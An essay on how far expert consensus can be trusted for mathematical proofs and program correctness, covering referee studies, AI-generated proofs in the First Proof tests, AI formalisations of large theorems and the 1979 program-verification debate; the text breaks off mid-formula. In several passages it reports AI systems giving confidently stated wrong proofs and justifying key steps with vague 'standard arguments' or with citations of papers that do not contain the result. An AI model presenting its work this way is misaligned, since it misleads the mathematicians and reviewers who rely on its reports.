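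Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, sent a questionnaire to 27 editors and got 13 replies. Of the eleven who said how much a referee should check, six wanted every proof checked in detail and five wanted only some checked that way. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness, with estimates of 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at middling ones. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that the illustration may overestimate referees. Suppose that 52.3% of referees catch nine flaws out of ten and the others approve every flawed paper. A flawed paper then gets through about 53% of the time. If sound papers still pass 95% of the time, one approval raises a belief of 0.7 to only about 0.8, compared with 0.88 in the illustration.

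A journal can accept a paper after an even weaker check of its proof. Geist and colleagues describe how this happened with the Arrow–Debreu theorem, a famous result in mathematical economics. An associate editor had picked the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check the mathematics thoroughly, and in 1953 Phipps strongly opposed publication. The editors accepted the paper anyway. They had one report of a few lines, with four typographical corrections, and detailed comments from the associate editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly himself. Economists then adopted the theorem very quickly, so the number who accepted it is little guide to how many had worked through the proof.

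Silence isn't reliable evidence of approval. One editor Greiffenhagen interviewed couldn't get anyone to give an opinion on a paper, and learned only from a conversation at a party that specialists doubted the result but hadn't yet found a mistake. Another interviewee spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they both thought was wrong, but they couldn't show where the error was. Such doubts may never reach print, so an outsider who sees no published objections can overestimate how much experts agree.

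The editors still valued peer review, which one of them said "adds a bit of certainty". They thought much of the later confidence in a result comes from use, because mathematicians often find errors when they build on it or try to prove it another way. A paper that nobody uses doesn't get this checking, however old it is.

### Do experts agree when they do read?

Journals seldom ask two experts to check the same proof, so they rarely reveal how often experts would disagree. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) tested this in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* by asking 109 active researchers whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and respondents who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted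 it.

The mathematicians split over an argument in undergraduate calculus, so the difficulty of research mathematics can't explain their disagreement. Pure and applied mathematicians judged the argument differently, which suggests that some of them were using different standards, as the paper's title also implies. If so, a buyer who hears that "mathematicians accept the proof" would need to know which mathematicians. But one argument can't show how often experts disagree about proofs, particularly if the researchers chose it because it was debatable.

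Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. They strongly agreed on the typical proofs, which used standard methods, but disagreed about an argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer. They regarded these two as unusual and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. Agreement is strongest for the kinds of argument that mathematicians read every day, so the results of Inglis and colleagues don't mean that mathematicians disagree about every proof.

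The name on a proof also affects how people judge it. In interviews described in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments that the researchers attributed either to other mathematicians or to undergraduates. They judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. Nine people are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the result fits what Greiffenhagen's referees said about themselves.

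Geist and colleagues compared referees' recommendations across several fields using a score called kappa, which is 0 if two referees agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.13 for neuroscience journals and information science conferences. It was 0.78 for one mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. This is some evidence that deductive arguments make it easier for experts to agree. However, the referees were deciding whether to accept papers, which also depends on how interesting the results are. Some conference referees admit that they haven't followed the proofs, and two referees may agree because they both trust a famous author.

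### When the author is an AI system or a company

Referees who save time by trusting an author have less to go on when the author is an AI system. A mathematician's reputation takes years to build, and errors can damage it. A new AI system has no such record, and its confidence may mean very little, because it can sound just as confident when its proof is wrong. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on research problems whose human solutions aren't yet public. Scientific American reported that when the organisers tried some systems on the first ten problems in early 2026, they got confident proofs of all ten, but only two were correct.

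OpenAI published its own attempts at the same ten problems on 14 February and initially believed that its proof for the second problem was probably correct. After the organisers' commentary and further analysis by others, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it now believed the proof was wrong. It still thought, based on expert feedback, that at least five others had a high chance of being right. The first opinion was not independent evidence, because it came from the company whose system had written the proof. The correction came from people who had no reason to protect the result and who could read the full text and compare it with the organisers' solution.

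*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test, held in June. Thirty experts judged 39 solutions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each solution. The organisers hid the systems' identities by giving them animal names. Referees could ask one another for mathematical clarification but had to make their own judgements. This comes much closer to the independent approvals in the illustration than ordinary peer review does. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections. But some answers were so close to the threshold for "minor revisions" that Scientific American called the final scores a slight toss-up.

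The referees noticed that AI-written proofs tended to explain the routine parts in meticulous detail and the hardest steps only briefly. Some proofs justified a key claim by appealing to "standard arguments", or by citing papers that didn't contain the result. This makes quick reading risky, because a referee who treats careful writing as a sign of careful thinking may miss these problems, though one who looks straight for the hardest step will probably notice them.

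The buyer's starting belief should also depend on what produced the proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of the refereed proofs from the June test, excluding those from one especially error-prone system, and only three of the 16 were correct. If the buyer starts from 3 in 16, and the experts are as good as in the illustration, one approval raises the belief to only 0.42. Three independent approvals raise it to 0.88, the same level that one approval gave from a starting belief of 0.7. Starting from 3 in 16 is harsh, because some flawed proofs are easy to repair.

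Such figures go out of date quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, the best system, ProofCouncil, passed nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The other three systems passed four, three and none. A pass allowed minor errors that were easy to correct. The organisers had also changed the scoring so that a wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank answer scored zero for correctness. If a system therefore leaves a problem blank when its confidence is low, the answers it does give are more informative. But ProofCouncil's success rate is not a reliable guide to other systems, or to problems unlike those in the test.

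When a company puts its name on a proof, it can also be hard to tell who is vouching for what. Greiffenhagen's interviewees all held authors primarily responsible for correctness. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman points out that OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its October manuscripts. The mathematicians it employs stayed anonymous, so readers couldn't judge their track records or ask which of them had read a particular proof. Friedman was also troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before other mathematicians could check the proofs.

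Outside reviewers can help, but a buyer needs to know which arguments they reconstructed and which results they took from the literature. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examines an earlier set of ten proofs, warns that a collection of favourable reports can make a question look settled when it isn't. An audit that doesn't cover every line can still be useful, as long as nobody counts it as a full reading.

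Friedman extends the worry about authority to proofs that a machine has checked. He believes results that Lean has verified, but says this is "basically an appeal to authority". He wouldn't say he knows one of OpenAI's results is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step that isn't compelling. Friedman thinks Lean automates the sceptic but is an unsatisfying substitute for a human one.

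Friedman is right that someone who reads only the words "checked in Lean" is relying on other people, including whoever ran the check and whoever wrote the software. Hardwig would reply that this can still be a good reason for belief. It also differs from relying on a referee's opinion, because anyone with the files can run the check again. Easwaran considered computer proofs a borderline case of transferability because the reader can run the program and inspect any part of its reasoning, but still depends on a computer. Using a separately written checker comes closer to getting a second opinion than repeating the check with the same software on the same files, which is no more independent than asking the same referee again.

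## What happened when accepted mathematical proofs were written out formally

Experts who accept an informal proof are in effect predicting that somebody could write a formal derivation of it. Until recently nobody could test many of these predictions, because formalizing one long proof could take a team years. AI systems have now turned some of the longest proofs in mathematics into derivations within weeks. Experts were nearly always right that the theorems were true, but less often right that the published proofs were correct.

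### The classification of finite simple groups

The hardest test so far is the classification of finite simple groups, Easwaran's example of a proof that mathematicians accept although it almost certainly contains some invalid steps. A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a member of the collection, and every member has another that undoes it. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, and so do all the ways of rearranging a pack of cards. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups:

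- the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the seven rotations of a regular heptagon
- the alternating groups, made up of the rearrangements of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps
- sixteen infinite families called the groups of Lie type
- 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements

Much of the difficulty lies in proving that the list of simple groups is complete. Testa (2026) explains in the lecture slides *CFSG* that the proof starts by supposing that some simple groups are missing from the list and taking the smallest of them. Every smaller group inside it then breaks down into simple groups from the list, and mathematicians use what they know about those to show that the missing group can't exist. The argument has to cover every case, because an unlisted group could exist in any case it left out.

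Experts announced the classification of finite simple groups long before they had a complete proof. Elwes (2006), in *An enormous theorem*, quotes Daniel Gorenstein, who oversaw the programme: "In February 1981 the classification of finite simple groups was completed." But Gorenstein had relied on a long unpublished manuscript about one type of group, the quasithin groups, and the manuscript turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap only in 2004, in a work of 1,221 pages (Samoilova, 2026, in the Russian science magazine N + 1). The theorem was true, but for 23 years people who said it had a complete proof were wrong. Elwes notes that many mathematicians were sceptical of the claim.

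*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) puts the theorem's original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In a Lean community (2024) discussion, one contributor thought it would be hopeless to get people to formalise such a long proof, and suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, finished formalising the proof in October 2026. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

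So a derivation exists, as the experts had said, though the agents found problems in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, errors in tables and dropped hypotheses. But the team also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations from the published record". According to Samoilova, some of these were published statements to which the agents found counterexamples.

Even a "minor" error can make a printed statement false. One example is a dropped hypothesis, a condition that is required for a lemma to be true but is missing from its statement. This often does no harm inside the original proof, because the author uses the lemma only where the condition holds anyway. But someone who uses the lemma for another purpose may apply it where the condition fails.

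Thirty-four deviations in 15,000 pages is about one per 440 pages. If they were spread at random, a 30-page paper would have about a 7% chance of containing one. This estimate is crude because the deviations vary in seriousness and some parts of the classification had many more careful readers than others. But it gives some idea of how many deviations remain in a literature that specialists have worked on for decades.

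### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most substantial of the 34 deviations concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains the definition, which needs some vocabulary. An involution is a transformation that changes something but undoes itself when you do it twice. The centralizer of an involution t, written C(t), contains every member of the group that commutes with t, meaning that it makes no difference which of the two you do first. A normal subgroup is a smaller group inside the larger one, of the kind that lets mathematicians break the larger one down. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of a group G that has an odd number of elements. Then G is unbalanced if, for some involution t,

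O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G)

The alternating group on seven cards, G, is an example. Let t swap card 1 with card 2 and card 3 with card 4. The three rotations of cards 5, 6 and 7, counting the identity, which leaves every card in place, commute with t and make up O(C(t)). But G is simple, so its only normal subgroups are G itself, which has 2,520 elements, and the subgroup containing only the identity. Since 2,520 is even, O(G) contains only the identity, and the other two rotations in O(C(t)) lie outside it.

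The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups. Cook reports that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. That proof could not have been expanded into a formal derivation, because one of its steps was false. The theorem is still true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how they avoided the faulty argument by a different route, which is the subject of the paper that accompanies the code.

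In DeDeo and Duede's terms, the thin claim that some derivation exists was right, but the thick claim that one follows the 1986 proof was wrong. The repair came forty years after publication and required new mathematics, which counts somewhat against Avigad's reply that a competent reader can usually see how to repair a mistake.

Parts of the classification of finite simple groups now have more than one formal derivation. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a separate Lean project on several of its component theorems. One is the Feit–Thompson theorem, which implies that every finite simple group with an odd number of elements is cyclic. Georges Gonthier and colleagues had already formalised it in 2012, in the proof assistant now called Rocq. Agreement between separately built derivations is good evidence against a fault in any one of them, and comparing them can show whether different people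 wrote down the same statement.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. After the flaw that Katz had missed in the lectures was found, Wiles needed about a year and Richard Taylor's help to repair the proof, which he published in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist who runs the Xena blog, later said he was 99.9% confident in the proof, and wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that most number theorists were 100% sure.

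Buzzard had funding for a five-year project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that its AI model Claude had done it in 11 days, working largely on its own. Claude wrote about 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran a program that compares the final statement with the standard one.

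The proof starts from the assumption that the equation has a solution for some prime exponent p. From that solution it builds a Frey curve, a kind of elliptic curve (a curve with a cubic equation). Wiles's argument shows that the Frey curve is modular. Roughly, this means the coefficients of a certain highly symmetric function match the numbers of solutions the curve has in arithmetic modulo different primes. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then turns this function into another of a very restricted kind, but no function of that kind exists, so the assumed solution cannot exist either.

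Buzzard judged that the formalisation faithfully follows the early literature and that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the mathematics from it. By his numbers, it could raise his belief in the theorem by at most a tenth of a percentage point. He found it much more interesting as evidence of what AI systems can now formalise.

The formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem also tests less of the literature than its size suggests. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a technical companion to the announcement, explains that Claude proved the deep theorems only in the special cases that the argument needs. If one of the original papers has a mistake in some other case, it could easily have gone undetected.

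Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, examined how closely the intermediate results match the papers. For each selected part of a paper, one AI agent compared the printed statements with the Lean code, and a second agent checked the comparison against both. Many of the Lean results were narrower than the printed ones or used different definitions. For example, the printed source calls a curve modular if it has any of several equivalent geometric properties, such as having a certain kind of map onto it. The Lean definition requires only a function with the right coefficients. Asher found no theorem in the code connecting the two definitions, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't need one.

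None of the differences that Asher investigated established a mathematical error in either the papers or Lean. However, he compared only selected results and relied on AI agents to read the papers. Claude's agents produced some false statements during the run, but these were faulty attempts to restate the mathematics, not errors by Wiles or Ribet. On the last day, for example, one agent approved a lemma that another refuted by working out a case that the first had "argued instead of computed".

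In 2024, Buzzard's own project found an error in the literature on divided powers, which are expressions that behave like xⁿ/n! in number systems where you can't always divide by n!. Mathematicians use them to build crystalline cohomology, an important tool in modern number theory. According to a commenter's summary of Buzzard's account in the online discussion *Ongoing Lean formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, a key lemma rested on a mistake. Experts believed that somebody could fix it because people had relied on the results for a long time without trouble, which is a sensible reason to believe the lemma but not the same as having checked a proof.

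### Two proofs with doubtful experts

Two older formalisations began because people who knew the proofs well weren't sure of them. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pile of oranges in a shop. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998, consisting of 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of computer code, data and results (Bailey 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). After years of work, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* said they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all of it. The journal eventually published it. Hales and many collaborators then spent from 2003 to 2014 writing the proof out formally. They found errors and published a list of corrections, but the theorem held.

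Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, started the Liquid Tensor Experiment in December 2020 because he had doubts about one of his own proofs. He asked for volunteers to formalise a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved about a new foundation for parts of analysis. He considered it perhaps his most important theorem so far and worried that few people would check the details of its proof. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the part that worried him most within about six months and finished the rest in July 2022, confirming that the theorem was right. The team also found a way to avoid some of the heavier machinery in the original proof, which helped Scholze understand why it worked.

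### When experts accepted a mistake

In a 2014 essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky described errors in two of his own published results. One was in a key lemma from an early 1990s paper that much of his work in motivic cohomology, a theory connecting geometry with algebra, relied on. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it without noticing the mistake. Voevodsky found it only around 1999, while lecturing on the material with Pierre Deligne taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be salvaged as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

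The other case was worse, because the main theorem was false. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a result about describing shapes in purely algebraic terms. In 1998 Carlos Simpson gave an argument implying that the result was false, but he couldn't find the faulty step in the published proof. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013. By his account, other mathematicians had enough doubts to stop using it, but nobody challenged him or Kapranov, who both had strong reputations.

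This is weaker evidence against consensus than it may seem, since experts who stop using a theorem have partly withdrawn their acceptance. But an outsider who saw that two eminent authors had published the theorem would have considered it accepted for more than twenty years. Formalisation exposed neither of these errors, but Voevodsky's fright over them helped persuade him to spend his last years on proof assistants.

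### True theorems and correct arguments

Expert consensus has been much more reliable about whether a theorem is true than about whether its published proof is correct. The classification of finite simple groups, Fermat's Last Theorem, the Kepler conjecture and Voevodsky's applications of his lemma all held up, although each at some stage depended on an argument that was wrong or incomplete.

Part of the explanation is that mathematicians have evidence for a theorem apart from its proof. Between 1965 and 1980 they found 21 of the 26 sporadic groups, and nobody has found another since. This would make the classification fairly believable even to someone who had heard that the proof contained a false step. The editors Greiffenhagen interviewed pointed out that a theorem's later use adds to the evidence.

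An example with invented numbers shows how far the two kinds of reliability can come apart. Suppose that 70% of accepted arguments are correct as printed, and that when an argument is faulty its theorem is still true 95% of the time. The share of accepted theorems that are true is then

0.70 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.985

Experts could therefore be right about more than 98 theorems in 100 while approving 30 faulty proofs. But the 95% figure depends on all that other evidence. A new and rather arbitrary statement that nobody has tested in any other way might have only an even chance of being true if its proof is faulty. The share of true statements would then drop to 85%, even though the experts read the proofs just as carefully.

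The kind of reliability that matters depends on how someone uses a result. The faulty 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem did not harm mathematicians who only cited the theorem. But someone who adapted the proof's method to a related problem might have carried the false assertion into a theorem that had no other support.

### What a fair test would look like

The theorems that people have formalised are far from a random sample. Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist, has for about twenty years kept a list of 100 theorems as a challenge for proof assistants. All 100 now have formal proofs, and Fermat's Last Theorem was the last to get one. If the list were a random sample of accepted theorems, and more than about 3% of accepted theorems were false, there would be less than a 5% chance of this result. But people chose these theorems because they were famous, and the list includes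 such facts as the irrationality of the square root of 2, so the result gives little idea of whether the proofs in a specialised paper from last year could be formalised.

People also tend to formalise recent results that have attracted a lot of attention, and papers like these get far more scrutiny than most. One example is Maryna Viazovska's 2016 solution of the sphere packing problem in eight dimensions. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* notes that mathematicians accepted it quickly, and it helped win her a Fields Medal.

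A less famous paper may get very little scrutiny. In September 2026 a mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a counterexample to a lemma in one of his joint papers. The main theorem of that section didn't need the lemma, so it was unaffected. But he then noticed that the paper had also described a key definition wrongly, and that all the later results depended on that definition. The person who sent the counterexample had missed this error, and so, apparently, had the referee. The mathematician believed he could fix it, though the work would be fiddly.

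Counting successful formalisations can also understate how often accepted proofs fail. If a theorem is false, nobody can derive it from consistent axioms, and a team that gives up may never publish anything. Even a team that succeeds may have had to add a condition to the theorem or find a completely new proof. A new proof confirms that the experts accepted a true statement, but not that the argument they approved was valid. As AI systems get better at finding new proofs, a successful formalisation becomes weaker evidence that the original proof was correct.

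In a fairer test, a team would pick papers at random from everything published in journals in a given year, including obscure ones, and fix each theorem's formal statement before anyone tried to prove it. The team would first work from the printed argument, recording every place where it needed more than routine detail, and only then look for repairs or new proofs. It would report separately how many arguments worked as printed, how many theorems could be proved only after a repair, how many were false, and how many it couldn't settle. It would also have to repeat the test for different fields, since Buzzard is much less confident about parts of the Langlands programme, a large body of research in number theory, than about Fermat's Last Theorem.

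In Xena's *The Annals Challenge* (2026), Buzzard's team wrote Lean statements for 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*, covering about 20% of the papers the journal has published since 2020. The team fixed the statements in advance, and these theorems have had much less time to gather outside support than Wiedijk's hundred. But they may not be representative of published mathematics, because the *Annals* is one of the most selective journals in the field and the team could more easily include theorems whose definitions already existed in Lean. A Lean proof of one of the 50 also would not show whether the journal's argument was correct unless somebody compared the two.

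Formalising the whole literature would remove the need for a sample. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, sympathise with this aim but worry that doing it as quickly as possible, as some have urged, could cause lasting damage. Haste would also spoil the test of how reliable consensus is. If AI agents replaced every broken argument and kept no record, the finished library would contain only true theorems, and nobody could tell how many of the original proofs had been wrong. To find out, the project would need to keep a list of errata like the one Axiom compiled for the classification.

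## Why agreement about programs is weaker evidence than agreement about theorems

Thousands of mathematicians took an interest in Fermat's Last Theorem, and people looked for counterexamples for centuries. A proof that a payroll program never overpays anyone might have three readers, all employed by the company that wrote the program. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that program verification was "bound to fail" because people trust theorems through the work of a community, and no such community could form around proofs about programs. They were wrong about what machines would be able to check, but much of their argument still applies to unwritten proofs, which no machine can check.

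### The argument of 1979

The argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A proof alone gives little confidence in a theorem. Most of the confidence comes from what other mathematicians do with the proof.
2. Mathematicians do this work only for results that they find simple and interesting.
3. Proofs about real programs are long and dull, and each is about a single program, so hardly anyone will read them.
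4. Nothing else can do the readers' job.
5. Therefore proofs about programs can't give much confidence in the programs.

De Millo and colleagues supported premise 1 with a story about two teams of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. At least one team's proof had to be wrong, but when the teams exchanged proofs, neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. A third team then produced another proof, which agreed with the American result, and the Japanese team reconsidered.

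In an earlier version of the paper, presented at a conference in 1977, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis list what happens to a theorem that people come to believe. Mathematicians read it, referee it, discuss it, put it into their own words, generalise it, use it and connect it with other theorems. Each of these is another chance to find a mistake. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of one law of number theory, and by 1979 there were more than fifty.

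Proofs about programs get almost none of the attention that proofs of mathematical theorems get. De Millo and colleagues wrote that a proof about even a "puny" program could run to dozens of pages, and that "nobody is ever going to read it." The specification could be just as unappealing to read. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 rates of pay. Nobody is likely to generalise a theorem about that payroll program or need it as a lemma.

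The 1977 version describes what happened to an elegant, fast text-search algorithm that came with a proof. Jim Morris had built it into a text editor at Berkeley, but a system programmer who didn't understand it later replaced it with a much slower one.

De Millo and colleagues also denied that people could assemble a proof about a large system from small proofs that somebody had read. They cited one estimate that more than half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages rather than tidy algorithms. Changing a single line can break a program unpredictably, so a proof about one version may not carry over to the next. This fragility also weakens Avigad's point that a competent reader can usually repair a small slip in a proof. A mathematician who repairs a lemma normally keeps the theorem, but by the time somebody notices a slip in a proof about software,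 customers may already be running the faulty program.

Premise 4 gets less attention in the paper, but the conclusion depends on it. De Millo and colleagues defended it by arguing that a fully automatic verifier was infeasible because formal proofs would be far too long. They imagined a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines of proof. They predicted that a verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for any real program.

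### Why unwritten proofs suffer most

Readers don't have to look for invalid steps in a derivation that a machine has checked, and a machine check is less necessary for an informal proof that many experts have read. A company that says its program "could be formally proved" often has neither a machine check nor expert readers. De Millo and colleagues compared a program's formal verification to "the imaginary logical structure that the mathematician conjures up" to describe a feeling of belief. That is a fair description of an unwritten derivation. In mathematics, leaving the derivation unwritten does little harm because the belief has other support.

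An example with invented numbers shows how much a large readership can add, even if each reader is careless. Suppose that everyone who works with a flawed argument has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw and saying so in public, independently of the others. With fifty such people, the chance that nobody speaks up is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

Suppose each person who works with a flawed argument has a 5% chance of finding and reporting the flaw, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is then about 0.08 with fifty people and 0.86 with three. A buyer who starts out 70% sure that the argument is sound and hears no objections for years should therefore become about 97% sure if fifty people have worked with it, but only 73% sure if three have.

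Programs, unlike theorems, can also be attacked, a difference the 1979 paper doesn't discuss. A theorem with a faulty proof often has other evidence supporting it. For a program, that evidence comes mainly from tests and everyday use, which mostly involve ordinary inputs. If the proof overlooked an unusual input, an attacker may search for it.

### The replies

Leslie Lamport's *Letter to the Editor* (1979) appeared as a rebuttal to De Millo and colleagues, but by his later account he was complaining about the journal that had printed their paper. The journal also published algorithms, and its rules for authors covered the form of the code and even the comments, but didn't ask for any argument that the algorithm worked. Lamport ironically suggested that the editors had taken De Millo and colleagues' advice. He thought De Millo and colleagues had made some excellent observations, but had presented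 the choice as one between ignoring verification and believing in an unrealistic version that only its most naive supporters defended.

Lamport's complaint suggests a sensible position between those two. An informal argument that readers can inspect is better than none, even if nobody intends to turn it into a derivation, and it deserves as much confidence as its actual readers can give it.

In *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009), Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan accept that people develop proofs and programs through a social process, but reject premise 4. They revive W. D. Maurer's 1979 comparison between verifiers and compilers. Programmers trust a compiler enough not to read the machine code it produces, and Maurer hoped that people would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

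People don't have to trust a compiler blindly, because thousands of users run unrelated programs through it and complain when it makes a mistake. The kernel of a proof assistant gets similar use. The social process that De Millo and colleagues valued can therefore still take place when it is applied to the kernel, and it benefits every derivation the kernel checks.

Asperti and colleagues also answer the objection about length. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages, even if it could assume set theory and elementary analysis, and that a proof from first principles would be almost inconceivably long. Asperti and colleagues reply that derivations can build on theorems already checked. By 2009 people had formalised several difficult theorems, including the four-colour theorem, in 30,000 to 75,000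 lines each.

There is some irony in how this became possible. De Millo and colleagues had proposed that a specification is like a theorem and a program is like its proof. They meant this as a criticism of verifiers, but logicians had already made the same analogy exact. In the Curry–Howard correspondence, a theorem corresponds to a type, which is a label for the kind of value that a piece of a program may produce. An ordinary type might say only that the absolute-value program Abs returns an integer. A richer one can be

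for every integer x, an integer y together with a proof that 0 ≤ y

A program whose type allows only non-negative results can't return a negative number, and checking the proof means checking that the program has that type. Lean and Rocq both work on this principle.

Machine checking does not answer every objection in the 1979 paper. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what a program should do, so the step from that idea to anything formal must be informal. Maurer conceded this when he answered that a proof of correctness has a formal part and an informal part, and that neither is any good without the other. Anyone who accepts the philosopher James Fetzer's later objection, that no derivation can guarantee what a physical machine will do, concedes it too. These doubts are about the formal statement and the system description, so they apply whether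 or not anyone has written the derivation.

In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admitted that he now had mixed feelings about the paper, though he still held that a good proof should explain why something is true. He also asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" A reader replied with the example of CompCert, a C compiler whose middle section has a machine-checked proof. Researchers had fed randomly generated programs to many compilers and compared the results. They found errors in every compiler they tried, but none in the verified section of CompCert after about six years of processor time. This is good evidence that a proof can make software more reliable without the many readers that premise 1 requires.

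### Five claims that didn't hold up

De Millo and colleagues did not object to proofs about short algorithms, which they thought people read and discussed like other mathematics. An example from ten years earlier suggests they were too generous. In 1969 Peter Naur published a program of about 25 lines that rearranges text. It may start a new line only where the original has a space or a line break, and it must fit as much as possible on each line without exceeding a maximum length. Colyer (2016) recounts in *On formalism in specifications* that Naur printed the program with a proof that it met these requirements.

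The informal proof was wrong. Within about a year a reviewer, Burt Leavenworth, noticed that the program puts an unwanted space before the first word unless that word exactly fills the line. In 1971 Ralph London, a leading advocate of program proofs, found three more faults, including that the program never stops unless it meets a word too long for a line. He published a corrected version with a new proof. In 1975 *Toward a theory of test data selection*, a defense of testing by John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart, described three faults that London had missed. For example, the program loses the last word of the text if no space or line break follows it.

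No derivation could have existed for Naur's program as printed, because the program didn't meet its specification. Several of its seven faults would have shown up if anyone had run it on a paragraph of ordinary text. Readers eventually found the faults, as premise 1 would predict, but it took them six years, even though the program was only 25 lines long and had become a well-known example.

#### OAEP

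Cryptographers write many proofs and read each other's with unusual suspicion, yet some wrong ones have lasted a long time. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of mixing a message with random bits before encrypting it with a cipher such as RSA. Their informal security proof was supposed to work for any function that, like RSA, is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key. Cryptographers widely believed it covered chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker can get any encrypted message decrypted except the one he wants to read. RSA Laboratories included OAEP in its encryption standard in 1998.

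A proof of this kind describes how to turn any successful attacker into a method for reversing the function. Since reversing the function is supposed to be too hard, no such attacker can exist. The difficult part is answering the attacker's requests for decryption without the key. Bellare and Rogaway's argument relied on the idea that anyone who constructs a valid encrypted message must already know its contents. In a 2001 paper, Victor Shoup pointed out that an attacker who has seen the encrypted target message might be able to alter it into another valid one without knowing the contents of either. He also proved that no argument of the standard kind could fill this gap for every suitable function.

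So the first link failed for the general claim, about seven years after publication. In 2001, Eiichiro Fujisaki and colleagues found a different proof for the case of RSA, which relies on a special algebraic property of RSA and gives a weaker numerical guarantee. Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a machine-checked proof in 2011 and reported that it fixed minor glitches in the earlier published ones. People who used OAEP with RSA had therefore relied on a true statement for a bad reason, as with the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

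#### OCB2

Rogaway, one of the most respected people in cryptography, published OCB2 in 2004. It encrypts a message and attaches a tag so that the recipient can tell if anyone has forged or changed the message. It came with a security proof, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. In October 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker could forge a message after seeing the encryption of just one message of their choice. Other cryptographers soon extended the attack to reading secret messages, and ISO then dropped OCB2 from its standard.

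The mistake resembles the dropped hypotheses that turned up in the classification of finite simple groups. OCB2 splits a message into blocks and hides each one with a secret mask. Write E for the underlying cipher, Δ for the first mask, and ⊕ for an operation that combines two strings of bits and cancels out if you apply it twice with the same string. If the first block M isn't the last one, OCB2 encrypts it as

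C = E(M ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ

If the message has only one block, OCB2 instead combines that block with a pad

P = E(len ⊕ Δ)

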